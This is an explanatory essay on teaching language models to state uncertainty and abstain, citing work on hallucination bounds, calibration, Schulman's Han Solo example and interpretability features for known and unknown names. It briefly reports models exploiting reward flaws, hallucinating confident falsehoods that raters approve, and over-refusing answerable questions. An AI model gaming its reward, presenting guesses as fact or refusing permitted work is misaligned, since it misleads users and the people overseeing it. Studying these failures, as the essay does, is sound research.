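# Training language models to admit uncertainty, as an answer to the limits of human fact-checking

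## Why can human trainers not simply check every fact?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but part of what they write is false. When a model confidently states a plausible falsehood, such as citing a court case or book that doesn't exist, researchers call it a hallucination. The problem has been hard to fix. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, recall the lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases, and Parvez (2026), in *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, still includes made-up sources.

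Companies pay people to correct the language models they build, but there are far too many claims for these trainers to check them all. Some critics regard this as a fundamental limit on training by human feedback. One reply is that trainers can leave most facts unchecked if they teach the model to state how sure it is and to decline to answer when it is unsure. Judging that reply requires knowing what trainers do and why facts are so much harder to cover than grammar or good manners.

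### From raw text to chatbot

Training starts with a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. The procedure minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x, where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

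A base model predicts text, and predicting text well is a different goal from making true statements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model made up sentences like this from scratch, nearly all of them would be false.

Trainers next teach the model to respond to requests by training it further on pairs of instructions and good responses from many tasks. Yang describes this step in *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. The first drawback Yang lists is that ground-truth data is expensive to collect. Ground truth means the correct answer, regardless of what the trainer believes.

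The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mostly judge answers rather than write them. OpenAI reports that, in early work on summarising Reddit posts, it trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which summaries people would prefer. It then tuned the language model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. Before the launch of ChatGPT, the company hired hundreds of people to demonstrate answers, grade replies and fix errors, according to a press article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) reposted. A "rater" is a person who scores or compares answers in this way, or a model that does so in a person's place.

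In this last stage, the model learns only from those scores. If a rater prefers an answer with a wrong date because the date looks fine, training pushes the model towards that answer.

### The coverage problem

Raters can judge tone and clarity by reading, but to judge a factual claim they usually have to look something up, which takes time. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company wants checked answers to ten million questions and each check takes five minutes. The checking would take about 833,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a full year of work for more than 400 people.

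A rich company could perhaps afford this, but the invented figures understate the work. They assume one claim per question, while an ordinary answer of a few paragraphs may contain twenty. Users also ask far more than ten million questions. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, estimates that 550 to 600 million people used AI daily in the previous year. If each asked one question a day, the ten million checked questions would amount to less than 2% of that day's total.

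Five minutes may also be too short to check a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models with no web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles, all wrong, and none gave the correct year. Each title was plausible for a computer science thesis, so a rater would have had to find the thesis to notice the error.

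The coverage problem is that human trainers can check only a tiny share of the factual claims that users may ask a model to make. According to Storchan, as models take on longer and more complex tasks, the number of separate factual claims grows. Each ought to have its own check, but human verification does not scale.

### Spelling and birthdays

Trainers do not check everything in other domains either. They correct some examples, and the model learns a pattern that improves its responses to examples nobody corrected. One might hope that correcting some facts would likewise make the model more accurate about others.

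Many facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that sees statements labelled "valid" or "error" and then has to label new ones. "Greetings" is valid and "Greatings" is an error, and a learner that has seen enough words can label new spellings quite accurately. It can't do the same with birthdays, because nothing else about a person, such as their name, job or home town, determines the date. Memorising a hundred birthdays doesn't help it predict the next one. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a learner can settle by rule without having seen that pair of numbers.

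Some silly-looking errors are systematic. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. A better model fixes that mistake. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three wrong dates in three attempts. Longer reasoning will not produce the date if the model never learnt it.

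### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a base model should get arbitrary facts wrong, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. The bound is based on an estimator that they credit to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the probability that the next item will be one the sample does not contain. So if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly a fifth of future mentions will concern people whose birthday the text never gave.

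When a base model has no information about a person's birthday, it still produces a date, because it has learnt to state birthdays about as often as human writers do, and those writers usually know the birthdays they state. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong.

In the 2025 version, any learning algorithm yields a base model for which, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

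Here err is the rate at which the base model produces errors, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that occur with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N. m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. With invented values of one billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the base model's error rate is at least about 19% minus δ.

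The bound assumes that each question has a single right answer and a single way to write it, and that chance picks that answer uniformly and independently of all other questions. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors; Kalai and colleagues expect the model to do worse if it does. The bound is informative only if δ is small. For the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total share in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to shrink δ, because whenever it differs from zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss. A model that replied "I don't know" to every unfamiliar birthday would escape the bound, but its δ would be large because it would use the phrase far more often than the training text does.

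Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of fixed questions, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would, they note, never hallucinate. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that later training must fail. But later training starts with a model that gives false answers about rare facts, and these are probably the facts that take raters the longest to check. Einstein's birthday is in any encyclopedia, but to check a birthday that appears in only one obituary, a rater has to find that obituary.

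More training text would lower the theorem's bound if the larger corpus repeated its rare facts, so Storchan goes too far in reading the 2025 paper as proof that more text would not help. Kalai and Vempala offer only the observation that in many collections a constant share of the items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Their result also does not cover invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. A published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page and indexes, so they see no statistical necessity for a model to invent references. Other causes, such as limited model capacity, may explain those errors.

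### The dispute of 2023

People were debating whether human feedback could make language models factual before these theorems appeared. At the launch of ChatGPT, MIT Technology Review (2022) quoted Teven Le Scao, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face: "Fine-tuning on human feedback won't solve the problem of factuality." He did not think the problem was unfixable, and expected models' ability to look up information to be key.

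*Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success*, an article by the journalist Craig Smith in the March 2023 IEEE Spectrum, contrasted the views of two well-known researchers, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Its subtitle was "OpenAI says the problem's solvable, Yann LeCun says we'll see", according to a copy of the opening posted to a science forum (C C, 2023). In an edited transcript of his conversation with Smith on HackerNoon, Sutskever hoped that OpenAI could teach ChatGPT not to hallucinate "by simply improving" the human feedback stage. He saw a high chance that this approach would "address hallucinations completely", but when he raised the question of whether the model would really learn, he answered "let's find out".

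Smith raised something close to the coverage problem with Sutskever, saying that an army of human trainers did not sound like an efficient way to teach a model about reality. Sutskever rejected the premise, claiming that pretrained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality". The trainers, who did most of their work with AI tools, had the narrower job of making sure the model learnt that "hallucination is not okay ever". On this view, human ratings shape what the model does with the knowledge it already has, and nobody has to use them to teach it facts.

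Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the flaw was more fundamental. As Smith summarised his position to Sutskever, language models lack an underlying, non-linguistic model of the world to refer to. LeCun (2023) praised the article when it came out, restated the question as whether AI systems must be "grounded in reality, not merely learn from language", and answered yes. Sutskever replied in the interview that images and video make some things quicker to learn, but that text alone is enough. For example, he said that a network trained on text places purple nearer to blue than to red.

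This disagreement matters less than it seems to for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't learn from a camera or from a rater's disapproval. LeCun's objection is stronger for errors about how the physical world works. Sutskever's claim that the models already knew everything they needed was too strong for facts like birthdays, but his plan could still work if a model can learn not to answer beyond what it knows.

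Later forecasts disagreed just as much. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said, "This isn't fixable" (Fortune, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected hallucination to be much better within a year and a half to two years (O'Brien, 2023). In September 2025, shortly after that period ended, Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, noted significant progress but wrote that the latest models still hallucinated. Sutskever's complete cure had not arrived, but that does not settle whether better feedback could bring one.

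### Honesty, truthfulness, calibration and abstention

Sutskever's plan makes sense only if a model can stop hallucinating without being right about everything. It therefore depends on distinguishing honesty from truthfulness, which everyday speech treats as the same. A speaker is honest if they say what their internal state supports, including how sure they are, and truthful if what they say is true, whatever they believe.

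Whether an answer is honest is separate from whether it is true. Suppose every document in a model's training text gives the wrong year for a battle. If the model gives that year and states that it is 95% sure, its answer is honest but false. Now suppose a model with no information about a woman's birthday states that it is certainly 14 October, and happens to be right. Its answer is true but dishonest, because nothing inside the model supports the certainty. Kalai and Vempala, who credit Evans and colleagues (2021) with pointing out this distinction, call honesty "truthfulness" and agreement with the facts "factuality".

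Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. (The δ in the theorem is a related but weaker measure, which concerns the probabilities of whole responses, not confidence stated in words.) The standard example is a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for her other predictions. A calibrated forecaster may not be useful, because, as Kalai and Vempala note, one who gives the yearly average every day is also calibrated.

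Abstention is declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It protects against error but gives the user less information, so a model that always abstained would never be helpful. A model with no record of a stranger's birthday can honestly either abstain or name a date and put its confidence at 1 in 365, but most people who ask would rather it abstained.

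## How is honesty training supposed to get round the problem?

Honesty training uses a limited set of checked questions to teach a model to answer when it is likely to be right and to say "I don't know" when it isn't. If this habit carries over to other questions, the model can stop presenting guesses as fact even where no trainer has checked the answer.

### Four premises

Three researchers worked out most of the reasoning between 2021 and 2023, though none of them wrote it as a list. It needs four premises:

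1. The model carries a signal of whether it knows. This signal, its internal confidence, predicts whether its answer will be correct.
2. The rule that links the signal to speech is the same for every fact. An example of such a rule is "answer if the chance of being right is above 75%, and otherwise say 'I don't know'".
3. A modest sample of checked questions can teach the model this rule.
4. The model then applies the rule to questions that nobody has checked.

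Birthdays show why this might work, even though the dates themselves follow no pattern. Suppose a model answers questions about people's birthdays, and its internal confidence is high for people it has often read about and low for everyone else. Its confidence would then help predict whether an answer is right, and it could learn that link from examples. Although the model won't learn anyone's birthday this way, it may learn to say it doesn't know when its confidence is low.

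Supporting Premise 1 requires experiments that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones using only information from the model. The signal has to predict correctness, which is not quite the same as familiarity. Kalai and Vempala's theory does not distinguish the two. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, their framework counts any statement in the distribution of training documents as a fact and has no separate notion of truth. Real web pages repeat falsehoods, and honesty training would not correct those the model has learned with confidence, such as the wrong year for a battle.

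For premise 2, researchers need to show that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in different subjects. If a model is right 80% of the time about films and 40% of the time about drug doses at the same internal confidence, a cut-off that suits films will let through too many errors about drugs. For premise 3, they need training runs in which perhaps a few thousand checked questions reduce confident errors without making the model refuse questions it could have answered. For premise 4, they need to test the model on subjects and types of question that were left out of training. Good results on new questions of the types used in training would be weaker evidence.

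### Why copying honest people is not enough

Training a model to imitate careful people is a flawed way to teach it to admit uncertainty. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained why in his December 2021 post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to give high probability to what human experts did in the same situation. An expert who knows more than the model seldom needs to ask a question or express doubt, so the model learns to do so just as seldom, although it lacks the expert's knowledge.

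Gao also described what the model does instead. Let x be the expert's response and h the information that the expert had and the model lacks. The model can't see h, so the best imitation it can manage is to average over what h might have been:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling a response from P(x) is equivalent to drawing a value of h from the model's prior beliefs and then acting as if the model had observed it. In the birthday case, h is the date. A model that doesn't know the date in effect draws one at random and states it as confidently as an expert who knows it would. By the standard of behaviour cloning, this is a perfect imitation of the expert.

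Trainers could in theory prevent this by including everything the expert knew in the prompt, but Gao thought this impractical because people rely on so much that they never write down. He also noted that the method "fails silently", because when trainers forget something, the model guesses without indicating that it is guessing. If the model instead has knowledge the expert lacks, it will ask needless questions and discard the answers, which Gao considered wasteful but usually less dangerous. Even with the same information, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely if it copies an expert who is good at it. Gao expected the problem to persist in models more capable than any human, since nothing in behaviour cloning rewards calibration.

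Gao saw more promise in reinforcement learning, in which an overconfident or underconfident model earns less reward than a calibrated one. (This holds only if a wrong answer earns less reward than an abstention.) But he also worried that a model might exploit flaws in the reward. Trainers commonly limit such exploitation with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, but the standard penalty treats a change in calibration like any other change. Gao suggested looking for a penalty that was small for corrections to calibration and large for other changes. He was optimistic about combining imitation with rewards, though he thought adjusting the existing methods would probably not suffice.

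When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it acknowledged the same difficulty and gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix (OpenAI, 2022). Reinforcement learning had no source of truth at the time, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The third reason was the one Gao gave. Supervised training, in which the model copies human answers, misleads the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", and the person who wrote the answer may know different things.

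### The Han Solo example

In 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave a fuller account in a colloquium at the University of California, Berkeley. Local News Matters dates the talk to 19 April. Schulman had led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his argument in some detail.

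Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts absorbed from the training text. Fine-tuning (the further training that follows pretraining) then teaches a function that turns facts from this graph into words. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph very likely holds that fact already, so the example adds no knowledge but teaches the useful behaviour of looking up the stored answer and stating it.

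Now suppose the data also contains a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", and that the graph holds nothing about this film. The answer is correct and the person who wrote it was honest, but training on it can still teach the model to produce a plausible film title when it has none stored. If the model generalises that lesson, it will hallucinate titles for other films too.

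The right demonstration therefore depends on the model. Suppose one model's training text covers the film and another's ends before the film was announced. The demonstration should be "Solo" for the first model and "I don't know" for the second. If the trainer gives "I don't know" to both, the first model learns to withhold an answer it could have given. The person writing the demonstration usually can't tell which model is which, even if they know Star Wars well.

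A second model can't easily write the training answers either. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because its knowledge graph is smaller. In an essay published within days of the talk, the natural language processing researcher Yoav Goldberg added that the small model may also copy ChatGPT's abstentions and so decline questions it could have answered.

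### Phrases from demonstrations, timing from rewards

According to The Decoder, Schulman proposes using the two kinds of training to teach different things. Demonstrations should include cases in which the speaker expresses uncertainty, questions a false premise or admits a mistake. The model learns the phrases by copying these demonstrations, but it doesn't learn when to use them, for the reason the Han Solo example illustrates. Reinforcement learning has to teach the timing, which Schulman called the "behavioral boundaries".

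Rewards can do this because the trainer no longer needs to know what the model knows. Suppose the trainer asks both imaginary models for the film's title many times, and scores a right answer high, "I don't know" somewhat lower and a wrong answer lowest. The model that has read about the film mostly answers "Solo", scores well and learns to keep answering. The other model makes up titles, nearly all of them wrong, and scores better when it says "I don't know". The same scoring teaches each model the behaviour that fits its own knowledge. The trainer still needs to know the correct answers to the training questions.

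Rewards alone are not enough, because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens what the model already produces. If a model never says "I don't know", no trainer can reward it for saying so. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, proposed training the model on some demonstrations of the phrase first, then using rewards. He said that how to stop a model from overusing the phrase was an open question, and warned that the reward scores are not easy to get right.

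The plan depends on premise 1, since a model can't admit ignorance at the right times unless something inside it registers what it doesn't know. Schulman claimed that language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, "at least for simple questions", in The Decoder's words. He was more cautious about long answers, which usually mix true and false claims, and about code, where a hundred lines may contain a single error. OpenAI's reward model at the time gave no useful measure of how much better one answer was than another. An answer with a small mistake and one that was entirely made up could lose a comparison in the same way, which makes it hard to teach fine distinctions. Raters also sometimes lacked the information to verify a statement, and Schulman warned that they approve of what sounds right.

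### Does supervised training teach a model to lie?

Goldberg claimed that trainers must use reinforcement learning for questions a model has to answer from its own knowledge, because "supervised training teaches the model to lie". He did not extend this claim to requests to summarise a given text or write a story. He defined reinforcement learning broadly, as any method that scores the answers a model produces itself.

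Goldberg argues that if the model knows the answer in a training example, copying it reinforces the right behaviour. If it doesn't, it may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Trainers want the model to generalise but don't know which answers it already knows, so according to Goldberg they can't avoid the damage.

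Goldberg said that this argument "provably holds", which is too strong. The reasoning shows that copying unfamiliar facts could teach a model to invent, but not how often a model would learn to do so instead of memorising the facts. Several readers made related objections in the comments. One argued that Schulman's account applies to fine-tuning that leaves the stored knowledge alone, whereas trainers who adjust the whole network may add the missing fact to it. The model would then learn that the film is called "Solo", as it would in pretraining. Only experiments that fine-tune models on unfamiliar facts can settle how much they learn to invent and how much they memorise.

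Another reader pointed to results for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training methods ChatGPT largely shares. In a chart from OpenAI's paper on it, models trained only to copy demonstrations hallucinated less than both base models and models further trained with reinforcement learning, the opposite of what one would expect from Goldberg's essay. A third reader replied that the chart pooled models of different sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and appeared only in the largest model.

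The InstructGPT result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning from human feedback will make a model more honest. But it is a poor test of Schulman's proposal, because InstructGPT's reward came from people's rankings of answers, while Schulman proposed scoring answers against ground truth, with a middle value for "I don't know".

Goldberg's "must" is also open to doubt. He argues against supervised training because trainers don't know what the model has learned, but they can partly find out by testing it. A trainer could ask the model each question several times and write "I don't know" as the demonstration wherever it kept failing. The trainer would still need checked answers, and would have to repeat the process for every new model.

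### What a thousand checks can establish

All these schemes use checked questions, so the coverage problem returns as a question about how many are enough. Opinion polls suggest an encouraging answer. Suppose a model gives false answers to 10% of the questions of some type. A company draws 1,000 of those questions at random and checks the model's answers. The 95% margin of error on its estimate is

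1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percentage points. The total number of questions of that type doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand checks give this margin whether there are a million questions or a trillion, much as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. At the five minutes per check assumed earlier, the work takes about 83 hours, compared with 833,000 hours for all ten million questions.

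The same method can test calibration, such as whether answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the company checks 1,000 of those answers, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Testing ten confidence levels this way would take 10,000 checks, or roughly 830 hours.

Teaching a model to admit uncertainty is harder than measuring whether it does, but there is a mathematical reason to expect that the teaching could take few examples. Kalai and colleagues use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which governs how many examples a learner needs in the worst case. It is the largest number of items that a family of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. The dimension is enormous for arbitrary facts, because any combination of true and false might be the right one.

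By contrast, the rules in the family "answer if internal confidence is above t" differ only in t. Depending on t, such a rule can answer any single question or abstain on it. But given two questions, no value of t makes it answer the one with lower confidence and abstain on the other, so the family's VC dimension is 1. If premises 1 and 2 are true, trainers in principle have only one number to teach, and a modest sample is enough to find it. In practice they adjust a large network, which may learn some other rule that happens to fit the sample. Goldberg gives the example of a model that learns never to answer questions about people, which he calls a very weak proxy for abstaining when it doesn't know.

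The statistical guarantee also covers only the average over the type of question sampled, not any particular fact. If 90% of the questions are about famous people, a model with a 10% error rate could be right about all of them and always wrong about obscure people. The average can hide errors on rare but important questions too. If 1% of the questions concern drug doses, a random thousand will include about ten of them, far too few for a useful estimate of the error rate on that topic.

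The guarantee also doesn't extend to new types of question. We can't infer for certain from a thousand random trivia questions in English how a model will handle legal citations or questions in another language. Kalai and colleagues note that prompts unlike the training data often cause errors, and they suggest that some models may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong. Random sampling therefore can't establish premise 4 once users ask kinds of questions that the sample didn't represent.

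The margin of error is valid only if the company checks every question it draws. If its checkers drop the ones they can't resolve, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary, the remaining sample represents only facts that are easy to check. Those are probably the facts the model gets right most often, so the estimate will look too good.

### Is knowing one's limits cheaper than knowing the facts?

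Sampling reduces the trainers' workload, but the model also has to estimate how sure it is. In a summary published with their paper on 5 September 2025, Kalai and colleagues write that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate". In their example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to determine its confidence.

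Their paper contains some support for the general claim. A model that gives every possible response the same probability meets their minimal standard of calibration without knowing anything about the language. More usefully, they prove that for arbitrary facts an efficient algorithm can produce a model with no miscalibration at all by this standard. That model still makes errors, at a rate that with high probability is at most

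sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N

where M is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has, and sr and N are again the singleton rate and the number of training examples. With the same invented values as before, a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the limit for birthdays is about 20%. So calibration can be cheap even where accuracy is out of reach. But this model still states false birthdays, and to stop it from doing so, something has to turn its low probabilities into "I don't know".

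Kalai and colleagues discuss a clearer example, a request to decrypt a message that no feasible amount of computation could decrypt. "I don't know" is a valid answer to such a request, and giving it takes almost no work.

None of this gives much support to premise 2, which requires a single rule for all facts. Total ignorance of Māori is easy to recognise from the question alone, so a model could handle the example by learning to abstain whenever it sees Māori text, without using any internal signal. That habit wouldn't help with an English question about a stranger's birthday. A model that has learned some Māori has a harder task, because it can't rely on the language of the question and has to judge each answer separately. Most questions people put to a large model are probably like this, on subjects it has learned well but not completely.

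A calculation can also take little compute and still give different results for the same fact. In the launch announcement for ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that the model could respond that it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer it correctly when the wording changed slightly. That was an early model, but its behaviour shows how premise 2 can fail even for a single fact, since the model had the answer but gave it only for some wordings.

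## Do language models know what they do not know?

Premise 1 is that a model carries a signal that predicts whether its answer will be correct. Researchers have found such a signal in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, in the confidence it states when asked, and in the numbers it computes while producing an answer. But the signal is imperfect, and it does not help with errors the model makes with high confidence.

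A useful signal gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC does not measure calibration. If a model gave every right answer 60% and every wrong answer 59%, its AUROC would be 1, although the wrong answers would look far more reliable than they are.

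### Asking the model for a probability

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Nearly all were base models. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options, and calibration generally improved with size. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also found better calibration in the more capable of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it assigned an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

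Multiple choice is an easy test, because the model only has to compare the options it is given. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

For open questions, the researchers first had the model write an answer. They then showed it the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". Without examples to follow, the model gave most answers a P(True) near 50%. With twenty worked examples, it became reasonably calibrated. Showing it several of its own attempts at the question also helped on short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

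The second estimate, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is better suited to abstention because the model makes it before answering. To train it, the researchers had the model answer many trivia questions 30 times each. If 20 of the answers to a question were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then attached an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

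They then tried the trivia-trained estimate on other tasks. The table gives its AUROC, followed by its Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower Brier scores are better. The last column is for an estimate trained on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
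| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Every AUROC is above 0.5, so some of the signal carried over, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on the new tasks. In arithmetic, the trivia-trained estimate ranked questions very well, yet its Brier score was more than four times that of the estimate also trained on arithmetic. On story passages it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, so a model that abstained below 75% would have declined passages it could complete. This is a problem for premise 2, which requires a given level of confidence to correspond to the same accuracy on every task. Training on more tasks helped, but on maths word problems, which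 neither version had been trained on, it turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this particular model has learnt. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so P(IK) at least partly reflected what the particular model knew. A measure of general difficulty would still be useful, but it would not reveal that a model had missed an easy fact because its training text ended too early, as in Schulman's Han Solo example.

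### Confidence after post-training

Most people use models that have had further training after pretraining, called post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the well-known finding in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

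Later work found the same pattern in free-form answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Base models were calibrated over these meanings, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training or step-by-step reasoning before answering could break this calibration.

Reinforcement learning probably harms calibration in part because it pushes probability towards whatever earns the most reward. A model that once split its probability 80 to 20 between two answers may end up at 99 to 1, although it has learnt nothing new about which is right. If that is the only change, a simple correction can undo much of the damage. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, a split of 99% to 1% becomes about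 86% to 14%. Kadavath and colleagues found on three tests that T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with human feedback, though they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar improvements in calibration for models trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Both temperature scaling and further fine-tuning aimed at calibration helped. In these experiments, post-training distorted the models' probabilities but left useful information in them.

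### Features for known and unknown names

Good predictions show that a signal exists, but not whether it affects when the model declines to answer. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and see how the model's behavior changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with Gemma 2, a family of small Google models.

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

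They asked Gemma for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. If the model got at least two details right, they counted the name as known, and if it got everything wrong, they counted it as unknown. They then looked for features that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of name. One feature was active on names the model could recall facts about. Another was active on unfamiliar or altered names, such as the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers.

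To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added a feature's direction d to the activations x as the model read the question:

x_new = x + αd

where α sets the strength. They used 100 questions about unknown names, some of which the chat version of Gemma already declined. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined almost all of them, and it could also be made to decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the network so that it could no longer produce that feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

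The researchers had found these features in the base model, before anyone trained it to decline to answer. This fits Schulman's proposal, because it suggests that later training can connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know". But the connection was incomplete. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

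### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They tested it with Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about his sport, as one would a base model, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked about his sport as a user would, its reply was an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

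The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. An unfamiliar name activated these features further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the strength of the "known answer" features. Strengthening them in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Underspecified". Other results fitted the account less well. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded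 that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

The same circuit helps explain one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which was enough to block the refusal even though the model did not have the answer. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

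In the Karpathy case, the signal reflected that the name was familiar, but the decision to abstain should have depended on whether this particular answer was available. If the circuit often works this way, models will be most likely to invent answers when asked for obscure facts about famous people.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors directly. They removed the questions that an earlier Gemma chat model declined to answer and compared its activations just before right and wrong answers. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

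### Reading confidence with a probe

A single feature may capture only part of what the activations hold. A probe is a small classifier that draws on all the activations at a chosen layer and token. In its simplest form it computes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the researcher fits on questions with known answers. The language model stays as it was.

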